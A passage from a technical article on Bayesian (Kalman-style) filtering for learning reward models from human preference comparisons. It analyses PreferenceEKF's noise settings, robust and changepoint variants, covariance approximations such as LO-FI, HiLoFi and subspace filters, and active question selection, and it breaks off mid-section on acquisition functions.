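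When U is small, the memory is N ≈ 1/√(iU) labels and the steady-state variance is P ≈ 1/(iN), which is accurate enough for most purposes. The filter ends up about as certain as if it had seen N labels from an annotator who never changed, and further labels don't make it more certain. Shortening the memory tenfold makes the steady-state variance ten times larger.

The value of i matters as much as U. With V = 0.07, a balanced comparison counts as about 3.6 labels, which shortens the memory from 200 labels to 106. Precision also grows with the square of the gradient g. If g is ten times as long, the memory under Bernoulli noise is only about 20 labels, so the same U can give very different memory lengths in two networks. If only every tenth label probes a given direction, the variance along that direction grows by 10U between useful labels, and the memory lengthens to about 630 labels, of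 which 63 are relevant.

Under the first set of assumptions, U = 0.0001 causes little forgetting over a budget of 60 labels. If a direction's variance starts at 0.07 and its precision grows by 0.25 with every label, the variance falls to about 0.038, compared with 0.034 if U were zero. The filter would also be slow to follow a change in the annotator's preferences. If the annotator's true weight jumped to a new value after the filter had settled, the estimate would cover about a quarter of the distance in the next 60 labels and would need about 140 to cover half. Zhou and Biyik mention adaptation to changing data as an attraction of filtering, but their synthetic annotators each have a fixed reward, so those experiments don't show how well their setting tracks a change.

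### Preferences that change

Adding U before every label is one model of change among several. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, organise many of them into a framework called BONE. The methods in it differ mainly in what they do to the belief between one observation and the next. Four of the options carry over directly to a reward model, with μ₀ and Σ₀ as the original prior:

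| Rule | Mean before the next label | Covariance before the next label | A direction that no label probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static weights | μ | Σ | stays at the prior variance |
| Added noise | μ | Σ + U | grows without limit |
| Decay to the prior | γμ + (1 − γ)μ₀ | γ²Σ + (1 − γ²)Σ₀ | stays at the prior variance |
| Reset at a change | μ₀ | Σ₀ | returns to the prior variance |

PreferenceEKF adds noise with each label. This is harmless for 60 labels, but after 1,000 an unprobed coordinate would have variance 0.17 instead of 0.07, and its samples would keep getting more random without any evidence from the labels. Decay to the prior avoids this. With γ = 0.9993, it adds about 0.0001 per label to a coordinate's variance when that variance is near zero, and nothing when it is still at its prior value of 0.07. However, the mean decays too, so a preference that the annotator expressed only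 once loses half its strength after about 1,000 labels.

Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023) use both mechanisms in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks*. They multiply the weights by γ and add noise q at each step. Positive noise lets the network keep adapting, and γ below 1 keeps the variance bounded. They also report that static weights can work well in practice even when the data change, which is a reason to try U = 0 first.

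These gradual rules poorly suit an annotator who changes abruptly, for instance after reading new guidelines. Changepoint methods consider every possible time of the last change. For each possibility, they keep a separate mean and covariance, computed only from the labels since that time, and update its probability according to how well it predicted the newest label. The number of possibilities grows by one per label, which is manageable for a filter with 200 coordinates and a few hundred labels.

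Preference labels make this slow because each one carries little information. Suppose the current belief assigns probability 0.9 to the answer it favors, a reset belief assigns 0.5 to either answer, and a change has a 1% chance of happening before any given label. A contradicting answer has probability 0.5 after a reset and 0.1 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds of a change by 5. It takes three contradictions in a row to make a change more likely than not, raising the odds from 1:99 to 125:99. Acting on it means discarding everything learned before.

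*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) observes that most existing methods assume either abrupt change or gradual drift. BONE includes a new rule that handles both. It computes the probability ν that the current regime is continuing. If ν is above a threshold, the belief decays towards the prior with ν in the role of γ. Otherwise, the belief resets completely. For a reward model, we often know when changes are most likely, because someone hired a new annotator or rewrote the instructions. At those times, it is probably sensible to keep the mean and multiply Σ by a constant greater than one. That leaves the old reward as the best guess but lets new labels revise it quickly. BONE also covers this option, as well as running several filters with different settings in parallel and weighting them by how well they predict, which would remove some of the guesswork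 from choosing U.

### Labels that are simply wrong

A surprising label can also come from a careless click, and the right response is then to discount it. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, do this with a method called WoLF, the weighted observation likelihood filter. It multiplies the log-likelihood of each observation by a weight W² (no relation to the prior covariance) that shrinks as the prediction error grows. In the update this simply replaces V with V/W². One of their weights is

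$$W^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (y-\hat y)^2/(V c^2)}$$

where ŷ is the prediction and c sets how large an error must be before the filter discounts it heavily.

In the parcel example, the prior guess was 10 kg and the first reading was 12 kg. If the second reading is 30 kg, the ordinary filter's estimate jumps from 11.6 to 19.8 kg, while WoLF's, with c = 2, moves from 11.3 to 11.6 kg. That reading adds 1 to the ordinary filter's precision but only 0.01 to WoLF's. WoLF's variance therefore depends on the readings, which fixes a drawback of the ordinary filter.

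The paper proves that a single corrupted reading can push the ordinary Kalman filter or EKF arbitrarily far from the posterior it would otherwise have reached, while WoLF keeps this distance bounded. In one experiment, small networks learned regression tasks from data in which a tenth of the targets were replaced with random numbers between −50 and 50. Two versions of WoLF were the only methods to beat online gradient descent on both median error and time per step. In a tracking test with 5% faulty readings, WoLF took no longer than a plain Kalman filter, while two older robust filters took 3.7 and 5.3 times as long.

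The theorem is less of a worry for preferences, because a label can't be off by more than 1. A milder problem remains when someone clicks the wrong answer on a comparison where the model was confident and right. For Bernoulli noise, the scaled error (y − p)²/V equals (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability the model gave to the answer it received. Substituting this into the WoLF weight gives a rule that nearly matches an explicit model of flipped labels with error rate ε, provided that c² = (1 − 2ε)/ε. For 7% flips, c is about 3.5. The pull of a label at q = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 is then 0.46, 0.52 and 0.11 under the WoLF rule, and 0.43, 0.50 and 0.11 under the flip model. The two therefore behave almost the same on preference labels, but the flip model is easier to explain because its setting is an error rate that someone can measure by asking the same questions twice. The WoLF experiments all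 use real-valued measurements, so they don't show how well either method performs on preferences.

A robust filter discounts surprising labels, which makes it harder to track real changes in the annotator's taste. The first evidence of such a change is a series of answers to which the model gave low probability. A single surprising label could reflect either a careless click or a new preference. Repeating a few of the surprising comparisons can distinguish the two, because a new preference will produce the same answer again and a careless click rarely will.

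### PreferenceEKF's settings and how they fail

Zhou and Biyik set all three quantities to a constant times the identity matrix. They searched for each constant by trying values spaced about a factor of three apart, and found that performance was sensitive to all three.

| Setting | Value | If too large | If too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior covariance W | 0.07 | Test log-likelihood rises for a few labels, then steadily declines (with small V) | Test log-likelihood barely improves (with large V) |
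| Process noise U | 0.0001 | The model doesn't learn at all | Numerical instability |
| Measurement noise V | 0.07 | Test log-likelihood barely improves (with small W) | Test log-likelihood rises for a few labels, then steadily declines (with large W) |

Multiplying W, U and V by the same constant leaves the gain K unchanged, because the constant appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The means then follow the same path, and only Σ changes, by that constant. So a filter with constant V has just two settings that affect its best guess, the ratios W/V and U/V, which is why the table lists W and V together. In PreferenceEKF these ratios are 1 and 1/700. The overall scale affects only the uncertainty, so tuning by the accuracy of the mean prediction could leave the uncertainty wrong by any factor. Zhou and Biyik average their predictions over sampled weights, so their results also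 depend on the scale, though probably less than on the ratios. With Bernoulli noise, the scale can't be chosen freely, because the model fixes V.

Zhou and Biyik describe the early rise and later decline as overfitting from very strong updates. This fits the one-label example, where a small V moved the mean too far and added too much precision, making it hard for later labels to move the mean back. Counting each label several times would produce the same pattern, as would a real change in the annotator if the test labels date from before the change. If the annotator did change, the filter should still predict new labels well while its score on the old test set falls.

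They also defend V = 0.07 by arguing that a prediction counts as correct whenever it gives the right answer a probability above 50%. That isn't very convincing, because they score their methods by log-likelihood and calibration, which both depend on the probability itself.

Their reason for adding process noise is that it weakly perturbs the weights and so prevents overfitting. But in a Kalman filter, U widens the covariance and leaves the mean unchanged, so later labels have more influence. A large U stops learning altogether despite this added influence, probably because it adds the same variance to all 200 coordinates. With U = 0.01, the variance of an unprobed coordinate would grow from 0.07 to 0.67 over 60 labels. Each new label would then cause a large jump along unprobed directions, far outside the region where the filter's linear approximation is accurate. This also limits how far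 U can be raised to follow changing preferences. Decay to the prior seems better for that, since it leaves those directions alone.

None of these values should transfer unchanged to another network. W = 0.07 gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.26, but the effect on predictions depends on the spread in Δ, which is 0.26 times the length of g. If g has length 1, nearly every comparison is close to a coin toss under the prior. If g has length 20, the typical Δ is about 5, so a typical prior sample gives one answer a probability above 99%. An easy way to set W before collecting any labels is to draw some weights from the prior, compute Δ for a few hundred random pairs, and adjust W until the spread looks plausible, perhaps between 1 and 3.

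### Checks on a running filter

Zhou and Biyik had 3,000 test comparisons for each task. Someone with a budget of 60 labels doesn't, but a filter offers a substitute, because it has to predict each label before it learns from it. Scoring those predictions is called one-step-ahead or *prequential* evaluation. The prediction should average over the belief about Δ, with mean m and variance s² = g^⊤Σg, and a standard approximation makes this easy:

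$$P \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

In the two-weight example, P is 0.50, 0.58 and 0.43 for the three labels. The log-probabilities of the observed answers are −0.69, −0.86 and −0.56. They average −0.70, and guessing 50% every time would average −0.69, so after three labels the filter is not yet predicting better than chance. With exact inference, the sum of these log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole sequence of labels under the chosen W, U and noise model, which Bayesians use to compare models. With an EKF, the sum approximates that value.

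The scores are noisy. If the model typically gives 80% to the likelier answer and that answer is correct 80% of the time, the average score over 60 labels has a standard error of about 0.07. Comparing two settings label by label on the same recorded sequence removes much of this noise. It also ensures that both are scored on the same questions. This matters because a learner that chooses uncertain comparisons will score close to −0.69 however good it is, so its average isn't comparable with one from random questions.

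A second check looks at the size of the errors. The standardised innovation is

$$z = \frac{y - P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

and z² should average about 1. In the example the three values of z² are 1.00, 1.36 and 0.75. An average well above 1 means that the filter is overconfident, and an increase partway through the sequence suggests that the annotator has changed. On a comparison where P = 0.5, though, z² equals 1 whatever the answer, so active learning weakens this test badly. It is worth spending a few labels on randomly chosen pairs to keep it useful.

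A filter with V = 0.07 fails this kind of test if it uses its own S as the expected squared error. In the one-weight example, S was 0.1325, but the squared error on a balanced comparison is always 0.25, and the gap widens as uncertainty about the weights shrinks.

If the interface shuffles which option it shows first, the average of z itself should be near zero. A consistently positive average means that the annotator favours the first option regardless of content, a bias that the Bradley–Terry model has no term for.

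### Keeping the covariance valid

A covariance matrix must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, since each eigenvalue is the variance along some direction. The update Σ − SKK^⊤ preserves both properties in exact arithmetic, but it subtracts one matrix from another of similar magnitude, so rounding errors can break them. If an eigenvalue becomes negative, the filter can no longer sample weights, and S may become negative, which reverses the direction of the update.

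This can be checked after each label by comparing Σ with its transpose and computing its smallest and largest eigenvalues, which takes very little time for 200 coordinates. Labels never increase variance and each predict step adds exactly U, so after n labels no eigenvalue should exceed W + nU, which is 0.076 for PreferenceEKF after 60 labels. With one covariance update per label, at most n eigenvalues should be noticeably below that limit. Finding more than n suggests that the code is applying labels more than once, each time with a slightly different tangent.

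Averaging Σ with its transpose restores symmetry but doesn't repair a negative eigenvalue. The *Joseph form* of the update is a better safeguard:

$$\Sigma \leftarrow (I - K H^\top)\,\Sigma\,(I - K H^\top)^\top + V K K^\top$$

This is algebraically equal to the usual update, but it adds two matrices that can't have negative eigenvalues instead of subtracting. It is also correct for any gain. In the one-weight example with Bernoulli noise, the best gain is 0.80 and leaves a variance of 0.80. If a bug or a deliberate adjustment makes the gain 0.90, the subtracting formula gives a variance of 0.75, so the worse update appears to leave less uncertainty. The Joseph form correctly gives 0.803, slightly worse than the best possible. That alone is reason to use it when clipping or damping the updates.

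*Square-root filters* store a triangular matrix L, called a Cholesky factor, instead of Σ itself. Σ equals LL^⊤, and a matrix of that form can't have negative eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues of Σ range from 1 down to one hundred-millionth, the singular values of L range only from 1 to one ten-thousandth, which suits 32-bit numbers much better because they hold only about seven digits. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a filter that does this for the last layer of a network. To update the factor, it stacks the square roots of the two terms in the Joseph form and runs a QR decomposition, a standard routine that returns the new triangular factor directly. The predict step can work the same way, with √U times the identity matrix in the stack. The paper's filter leaves process noise out of the stored factor to save computation,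 but this shortcut is unnecessary with 200 coordinates.

Rounding may also explain why PreferenceEKF became unstable with a tiny U. Zhou and Biyik's appendix gives the subtracting form of the update, and their code uses JAX, which defaults to 32-bit numbers. Adding 0.0001 to every eigenvalue before each label keeps them all well away from zero, since 0.0001 is about 25,000 times the rounding error in a number the size of W. If U was keeping the filter stable by protecting it from rounding errors, a square-root filter should remain stable with U = 0, and U could then be chosen only for how quickly old labels should lose influence.

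## Choosing which weights carry uncertainty

The size of the covariance Σ grows with the square of the number of weights it covers. PreferenceEKF keeps it small by tracking 200 subspace coordinates, each of which moves the weights together along a fixed direction. Several other ways to shrink the filter differ in how much memory and computation they need and in how they treat the directions they don't track. Some leave those directions as uncertain as they were under the prior, and others treat them as known exactly.

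### What the full filter costs

A reward model with 17 inputs describing a robot's state and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, counting biases. The first layer has 1,152, the second has 4,160 and the output layer has 65. The full covariance matrix of these weights has about 29 million entries and takes up 116 megabytes in 32-bit numbers.

*Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy, 2021) says the time per observation grows as D³ for a network with D weights. Chang and colleagues give the same figure and attribute it to inverting a D × D matrix. A single preference label doesn't require that inversion, because S is one number. The update multiplies Σ by H and subtracts one outer product. Each step takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Sampling weights from the belief is slower because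 it needs a Cholesky factorisation, but even that takes only seconds, at about 52 billion arithmetic operations.

So the full filter is practical for a network of this size. Duran-Martin and colleagues ran one for 5,000 steps on networks with up to about 4,600 weights. Zhou and Biyik didn't include one in their comparisons, so their results don't show how much is lost by using the subspace. The full filter becomes impractical for larger networks. The largest in their scaling tests has about two million weights, and its full covariance would fill 16 terabytes.

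### Keeping only the variances

The option that needs the least memory is a diagonal filter, which stores one variance per weight and no covariances. In the earlier example with speed and grip force, the second label was about the sum of the two weights. After that label, the full filter has variance 1.26 for the sum and 1.79 for the difference. Deleting the covariance makes both 1.52. The diagonal filter therefore overstates the uncertainty about the sum, which the annotator has just judged, and understates the uncertainty about the difference.

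The problem gets much worse with more weights. Suppose a comparison depends equally on all 5,377 weights, and Δ has variance 4 under the prior. A label at p = 0.5 adds 0.25 to the precision of Δ, so its variance should fall to 2. But a diagonal filter spreads the information over all the weights and lowers each weight's variance by only about one part in 10,000, so the variance of Δ falls only to 3.9996. If the same comparison came up again, the filter would respond almost as strongly as before, so in effect it does gradient descent with a learning rate that hardly declines.

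*Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) makes the connection with ordinary training precise by giving each weight its own one-dimensional Kalman filter, with the backpropagated gradients as observations. The best value for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so it changes whenever they do. A diagonal filter has no covariances with which to predict that change, so Aitchison models the change as process noise.

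The steady-state formula for a single direction then gives a familiar result. For small U, the variance settles near √(U/i), where i is the precision that each observation adds. Aitchison writes the process noise as η² and approximates i by the average squared gradient of the loss, which gives

$$P \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\langle \text{gradient}^2 \rangle}}$$

This is the step size that Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, applies to each weight. When the gradients carry little information, the variance stays at its prior value and the filter becomes stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a constant learning rate. The equivalence with Adam also requires fixed noise. If the noise were proportional to the current variance, as in some fading-memory filters, the step would be divided by the mean square of the gradient instead of its square root.

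Aitchison tested the resulting optimiser, AdaBayes, on two image-classification datasets with two network designs. One of its two versions always did best among the adaptive optimisers, though plain SGD sometimes beat them all. The experiments measured accuracy and loss, so they don't show whether the variances measure uncertainty well. For reward models, the derivation suggests that a diagonal filter needs some process noise even if the annotator never changes.

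Diagonal filters have done badly in direct comparisons. Duran-Martin and colleagues tested them on contextual bandit problems, where a learner sees a situation, picks an action and sees only that action's reward. In a film-recommendation simulator, the diagonal filter over all weights ran fastest but earned the least reward. It also did very poorly on a bandit version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Chang and colleagues found two diagonal filters among the least sample-efficient methods for classifying pictures of clothing. They say their experience doesn't match other researchers' claim that diagonal beliefs suffice in deep enough networks.

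### One block per layer

A compromise is to keep a full covariance within each layer and ignore covariances between layers. In the example network, the second layer holds most of the weights, so the blocks still need 18.6 million entries, about two thirds of the full matrix. Using one block for each unit's incoming weights would need about 295,000 entries.

A Kronecker factorisation goes further by approximating each layer's block as the product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The second layer then needs about 8,300 numbers instead of 17 million. On several classification and regression tasks, Chang and colleagues' filter gave better predictive probabilities than an online Laplace method, which usually stores its precision in such blocks. The Laplace method also refits the weights by gradient descent on stored data, so the comparison doesn't isolate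 the effect of the blocks.

Ignoring covariances between layers loses information because the reward depends on products of weights in different layers. With the common ReLU activation, doubling all the weights into a hidden unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every reward unchanged. A label therefore constrains the product of the two sets of weights much more than either set alone. A block filter can only represent this constraint as separate uncertainty about each layer.

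### A few correlated directions on top of the diagonal

Chang and colleagues call their filter LO-FI, for low-rank extended Kalman filter. It stores the precision in two parts:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \Upsilon + B B^\top$$

Υ is diagonal, and B has one row per weight and L columns, where L is the rank, usually around 10. For a preference label, the update works as follows:

1. Add a column to B. With Bernoulli noise this is √(p(1 − p)) g, which makes BB^⊤ grow by exactly the precision that the label adds.
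2. Compute the gain from the enlarged B and move the mean.
3. Use a singular value decomposition (SVD) to rewrite B as perpendicular columns, ordered by how much precision each one carries.
4. Keep the top L columns, and add the diagonal part of the discarded one to Υ.

The last step preserves the precision matrix's diagonal entries exactly and loses only the correlations in the discarded direction. With no columns (L = 0), LO-FI is a diagonal filter. In the two-weight example, LO-FI gives the sum a variance of 1.22 with L = 1 and 1.48 with L = 0, compared with 1.26 for the full filter.

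The main experiment trained a classifier with 648,010 weights on the clothing pictures, one picture at a time. LO-FI with rank 10 needed fewer examples to learn than SGD with a buffer of ten examples, and far fewer than the diagonal filters. Raising the rank from 1 to 50 helped until about 10, after which the gains levelled off. On a small regression problem about buildings' energy use, a full-covariance filter learned fastest, followed by LO-FI and then a related low-rank method called L-RVGA. L-RVGA slightly beat LO-FI on some other datasets but took about 20 times as long. A version of LO-FI that reduced computation by replacing the SVD with orthogonal projections did no better than a diagonal filter, so it matters which directions the filter keeps.

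LO-FI also found that predictions averaged over networks sampled from the belief could be worse than predictions from the mean weights alone. This is probably because the Gaussian belief is only meant to be accurate where the linear approximation is, and samples can fall far outside that region. Passing the samples through the linearised model instead gave better predictions than the mean weights did. PreferenceEKF passes its samples through the full network, so the same comparison would be worthwhile there.

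### Being Bayesian about the last layer

The last layer of the example network has 65 weights, so a filter over them needs a covariance matrix of only 4,225 entries. The filter treats the rest of the network as a fixed set of 64 features. This makes the reward difference linear in the uncertain weights, so only the logistic label still requires an approximation. The output bias cancels when two segments have equal length, because it adds the same amount to both.

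Last-layer methods need good features, which a handful of labels can't train, so most of them keep all the data and periodically retrain the hidden layers by gradient descent. Duran-Martin and colleagues compared their subspace filter with one such method, neural-linear, on the MNIST bandit. The subspace filter earned more reward with every network they tried, even when neural-linear could store all past observations. On film recommendations, neural-linear did worse with a second hidden layer, which the researchers attribute to overfitting in the hidden layers, where the method doesn't track uncertainty. It also did worse when it could store only the last 100 observations.

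Results from preference learning give more support to modeling uncertainty only in the last layer. One of Zhou and Biyik's comparison methods retrains the network on all labels and then samples only the last-layer weights. Its test log-likelihood showed no statistically significant difference from PreferenceEKF's. On those tasks, training the features well may have mattered more than tracking uncertainty about them.

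*Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* combines the two approaches in a filter called HiLoFi. It keeps a full covariance for the last layer and a low-rank covariance for the hidden layers, and updates both from each observation without storing data. The paper bounds the error in the covariance at each step by three terms: process noise that the filter leaves out to save time, the discarded hidden-layer directions, and the missing covariance between the last layer and the hidden layers. The bound doesn't cover errors from linearising the network.

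HiLoFi's low-rank covariance gives the directions it doesn't track zero variance, apart from a small allowance for process noise, whereas LO-FI's low-rank *precision* leaves its untracked directions at roughly their prior variance. A learner that uses HiLoFi to choose questions will therefore not choose any to learn about the untracked directions.

The paper's experiments suggest that these choices matter most when the learner's decisions determine what data it gets. When every MNIST digit came with its correct label, the methods did not clearly differ. In the bandit version, HiLoFi and two related low-rank methods earned the most reward. On data from a video recommender, HiLoFi had the highest daily reward and the second-lowest running time. In Bayesian optimisation, where the learner searches for the maximum of an unknown function, a last-layer method that retrains on stored data found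 better values but took longer. Choosing which preference questions to ask is closer to the bandit problem than to classification, though the paper doesn't test it.

### A subspace of the weights

A subspace filter changes all layers, but only along fixed directions. It writes the weights as θ = Aw + θ*, where w holds the d subspace coordinates, and runs an ordinary EKF on w. The preference update stays the same except that A^⊤g replaces the gradient g. The weights cannot move in directions outside the column space of A, and the filter treats their values in those directions as known.

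Duran-Martin and colleagues built on earlier research, which found that gradient descent can often train a network well within a random subspace if its dimension d exceeds some threshold. In the film simulator, their subspace filters beat every other method by a large margin. On an easier dataset of space-shuttle readings, they also beat the filter with a full covariance over all weights. Using a subspace reduces computation, but it also changes the prior by ruling out most of the ways the weights could have moved, and that may have helped it beat the full filter. Many of the differences on the easier datasets fell within the error bars, and the researchers call that benchmark too simple to be reliable.

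A random subspace can work because projecting onto it roughly preserves the angles between the gradients of different comparisons. If every weight has the same prior variance and the network is close to linear around θ*, the full filter's predictions depend on the gradients only through their dot products. One comparison then provides information about others with similar gradients, but not about those with perpendicular gradients. With 200 random directions in the example network, A^⊤g retains on average only 200/5,377, or 3.7%, of the squared length of g, but the typical error in the cosine between two gradients is 0.07 to 0.10.

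So a random-subspace filter behaves approximately like the full filter with a smaller prior variance. PreferenceEKF's W = 0.07 per coordinate corresponds to about 0.0026 per weight. Doubling d also doubles the prior variance of Δ unless W is halved. Duran-Martin and colleagues found that performance usually rose with d and then levelled off or fell. They don't explain this, but part of the reason may be that the prior widens with each added coordinate.

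### The costs side by side

The table shows how many numbers each belief needs for the 5,377-weight network, besides the weights, and the approximate time per label. Every method also runs backpropagation. D is the number of weights, L is the rank (10 here), d is the number of subspace coordinates (200 here), and D_last and D_hidden are the numbers of weights in the last layer and the hidden layers.

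| Belief | Numbers stored | For this network | Time per label | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | D² | 28.9 million | D² | Nothing beyond the EKF's own approximations |
| Diagonal | D | 5,377 | D | All correlations |
| One block per layer | Sum of squared layer sizes | 18.6 million | Same as storage | Correlations between layers |
| LO-FI | D(L + 1) | 59,000 | DL² | Correlations in the weaker directions |
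| Last layer only | D_last² | 4,225 | D_last², plus any retraining | Uncertainty in the hidden layers |
| HiLoFi | D_last² + D_hidden L | 57,000 | D_last³ + D_hidden L² | Weaker hidden directions, and correlations between hidden and last layers |
| Subspace | d² + Dd | 1.1 million | d² + Dd | All movement outside the subspace |

Duran-Martin and colleagues give the subspace filter's operation count as order d³ rather than d². As with the full filter, updating on a single label doesn't require d³ operations, but sampling does. At d = 200, d³ is a few million operations, which hardly matters.

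The projection matrix A takes up nearly all of the subspace filter's memory. It has 1,075,400 entries, while the covariance has 40,000. For a model with a million weights, A would need 200 million entries, or 800 megabytes. Duran-Martin and colleagues suggest using a sparse random matrix for larger models.

With a budget of 60 labels, LO-FI can avoid much of this trade-off by setting L = 60. Each label adds one column to B, so the filter never discards anything, and its belief is exactly that of the full-covariance EKF. This also holds with process noise, because LO-FI's predict step is exact. For the example network, the filter stores about 328,000 numbers, less than a third of what PreferenceEKF stores. For two million weights, it needs about half a gigabyte, while the full covariance needs 16 terabytes.

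Sampling would be a problem with W = 0.07 for all 5,377 weights. A sample from the prior would typically lie a distance of 19 from the mean, while the entire weight vector has a length of only about 11 under a common initialisation, so most samples would be useless networks. The filter would need a much smaller W, and probably the linearised predictions that Chang and colleagues recommend. Neither they nor Zhou and Biyik tried this filter on preference labels, but it is the obvious baseline for any subspace method with a small budget.

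### How PreferenceEKF builds its subspace

Zhou and Biyik construct A and θ* before the filter sees any labels:

1. Collect labels for eight warm-up comparisons. With the budget of 60, the method uses 68 labels in total.
2. Train the full network on these eight for 420 steps of SGD, using one comparison per step, a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Training visits each comparison about 50 times.
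3. Record the weights after every step. Throw away the first 20 records and keep every second one of the rest, which leaves 200.
4. Stack the 200 records into a matrix and apply an SVD. Its top 200 directions become the columns of A.
5. Use the final weights as the offset θ*.
6. Start the filter at w = 0 with variance 0.07 in every coordinate.

(The appendix gives the shape of A as 200 by the number of coordinates. It should have one row per weight, as in the main text.)

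Keeping the top 200 directions from the SVD discards nothing, because a matrix with 200 rows has at most 200. The subspace therefore contains all linear combinations of the 200 recorded settings.

Those settings may not vary much. Each SGD step moves the weights along the reward-difference gradient of one of the eight comparisons, plus momentum from earlier steps. If the gradients hardly changed during training, eight directions and the starting point would describe all 200 records almost perfectly. The remaining directions would capture small changes in the gradients and, at the extreme, rounding error. PreferenceEKF nevertheless gives every direction the same prior variance. The singular values from step 4 are worth checking when using the method, because they would show how many directions capture more than these small changes.

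Step 6 differs from the original subspace filter. Duran-Martin and colleagues also run their EKF over the warm-up data, so those observations count twice, once in the offset and once in the belief. PreferenceEKF more cautiously uses the warm-up labels only for the offset and the directions, and its covariance starts as if no labels had been observed. The original method also has much more warm-up data. Its tabular experiments use 20 trials of each action, or 140 observations for seven actions.

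PreferenceEKF often predicts much better than the comparison methods right after the warm-up, before the filter has processed any labels. This is probably because it averages predictions over samples from the prior. A sample typically lies 3.7 from θ*, the weights that SGD fitted to the warm-up data. That distance is about a third of the length of a typical weight vector, so the samples' predictions differ a lot. Averaging them pulls the probabilities towards 50%, which improves the log-likelihood of a network that is overconfident after eight labels. Zhou and Biyik instead suggest that PreferenceEKF is less overfitted to the initial data because its belief starts as a zero-mean Gaussian in the subspace. But w = 0 corresponds to θ*, so the mean of that Gaussian is just as fitted to those data.

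### SVD directions or random ones

Performance was poor when Zhou and Biyik generated the records in step 2 with Adam instead of SGD. They suspect that Adam reduces the loss efficiently but produces less varied records, so the subspace is too narrow. They cite earlier findings that a useful subspace requires SGD with a high, constant learning rate. Another possible explanation is that Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which turns its path away from the comparison gradients. Those gradients are the directions that labels inform, and SGD's path stays close to them.

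They also replaced the SVD directions with random ones and varied d. The SVD did better in small subspaces, but random directions matched it as d grew and sometimes did better. Duran-Martin and colleagues found a similar pattern on tabular data, where the SVD was usually much better at low dimensions. On MNIST with 470 coordinates, the difference was small. These results would make sense if the SVD finds a few useful directions and fills the rest of the subspace with fairly arbitrary ones. However, the evidence for reward models is limited because the preference ablation covers only one simulated walking task with three random seeds.

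Random directions have the advantage of not needing warm-up labels. In another experiment, Zhou and Biyik gave none of the methods initial data and chose PreferenceEKF's subspace at random. PreferenceEKF still outperformed all the comparison methods on average over the 12 tasks, with five seeds each. The offset here has to be a randomly initialised network, because the hidden layers of a network with all its weights at zero receive no gradient.

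Random directions therefore look like the better default for a small network and a budget of 60 labels. They remove the SGD stage, along with its learning rate and choice of optimiser, and leave all the labels for the filter. The SVD is worth the extra work when limited memory forces d well below 200.

### Images and the size of the observation

Some robots receive only camera images. Zhou and Biyik write that such input is difficult for PreferenceEKF because the computation required for an EKF update grows with the cube of the observation's dimension. A segment of ten colour frames at 84 × 84 pixels contains 211,680 numbers, which would make an update infeasible.

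That growth doesn't apply here, though it does occur in many filtering problems. The cube comes from inverting S, which has one row and one column for each number the filter predicts. A filter that tracked a robot's position by predicting its next camera image would have an S with 211,680 rows. A preference filter predicts the label. The images are inputs to the reward model, like the 17 state variables, and they affect the update only through the gradient g. The appendix gives the label two components, so S is a 2 × 2 matrix however many pixels there are. Even processing 100 labels in one step would only make S 200 × 200.

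Their workaround is still useful, but the reason is that freezing the image network keeps the projection matrix A small enough to fit in memory. They use ResNet18, an image network that other researchers had trained on a large set of photographs, to turn each frame into an embedding of 512 numbers. They fine-tune the whole model on the warm-up labels, freeze ResNet18, and run the filter only on the part that turns embeddings into rewards. That part has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 197,000 weights, so with 500 random directions, A has about 99 million entries. Including ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights would increase A to more than five billion entries, or about 22 gigabytes.

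Another part of the workaround seems unnecessary. To shrink the supposed observation, it averages the embeddings over all the frames in a segment and computes the preference from the average. This discards the order of the frames, and a nonlinear reward applied to an average generally differs from the sum of the rewards for each frame. Scoring each embedding separately and adding the results would preserve the original reward model and leave S the same size. The extra computation would be small compared with running ResNet18.

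The image experiments started from 150 labelled comparisons instead of eight, and fine-tuning ran for 3,000 batches. The model therefore learned much of the annotator's preferences through gradient descent before the filter started. On three tasks with five seeds each, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks. As with a last-layer filter, its uncertainty covers only how to score the features. If the frozen image network can't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one, the filter can't represent that limitation or correct it with more labels.

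## Using the posterior to choose the next comparison

Some comparisons are much more informative than others. If the posterior already gives option a a 99% chance of winning, the annotator's answer will rarely change anything. An *acquisition function* scores every unlabelled comparison by how useful its label is likely to be, and an active learner asks about the one with the highest score. PreferenceEKF chooses each of its 60 questions as follows:

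1. Draw M = 100 settings of the subspace coordinates from the Gaussian posterior, and convert each into a full set of network weights.
2. Run all 100 networks on each of the 150,000 comparisons in the pool, which gives 100 predicted probabilities per comparison.
3. Turn each set of 100 probabilities into a score.
4. Show the annotator the comparison with the highest score, and update the posterior on the answer.

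In the experiments, the control is a random version that skips the first three steps and picks any comparison from the pool.

### Three ways to score a comparison

All three common scores are computed from the M predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one comparison. Two of them use the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and zero when the answer is certain.

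*Predictive entropy* is the entropy of the average prediction, $h(\bar p)$. It is high whenever the answer is hard to predict, even if the only reason is that the two options are equally good. A learner that chooses comparisons by predictive entropy can keep choosing near-ties long after it has learned that they are near-ties.

*Information gain* removes that part of the uncertainty:

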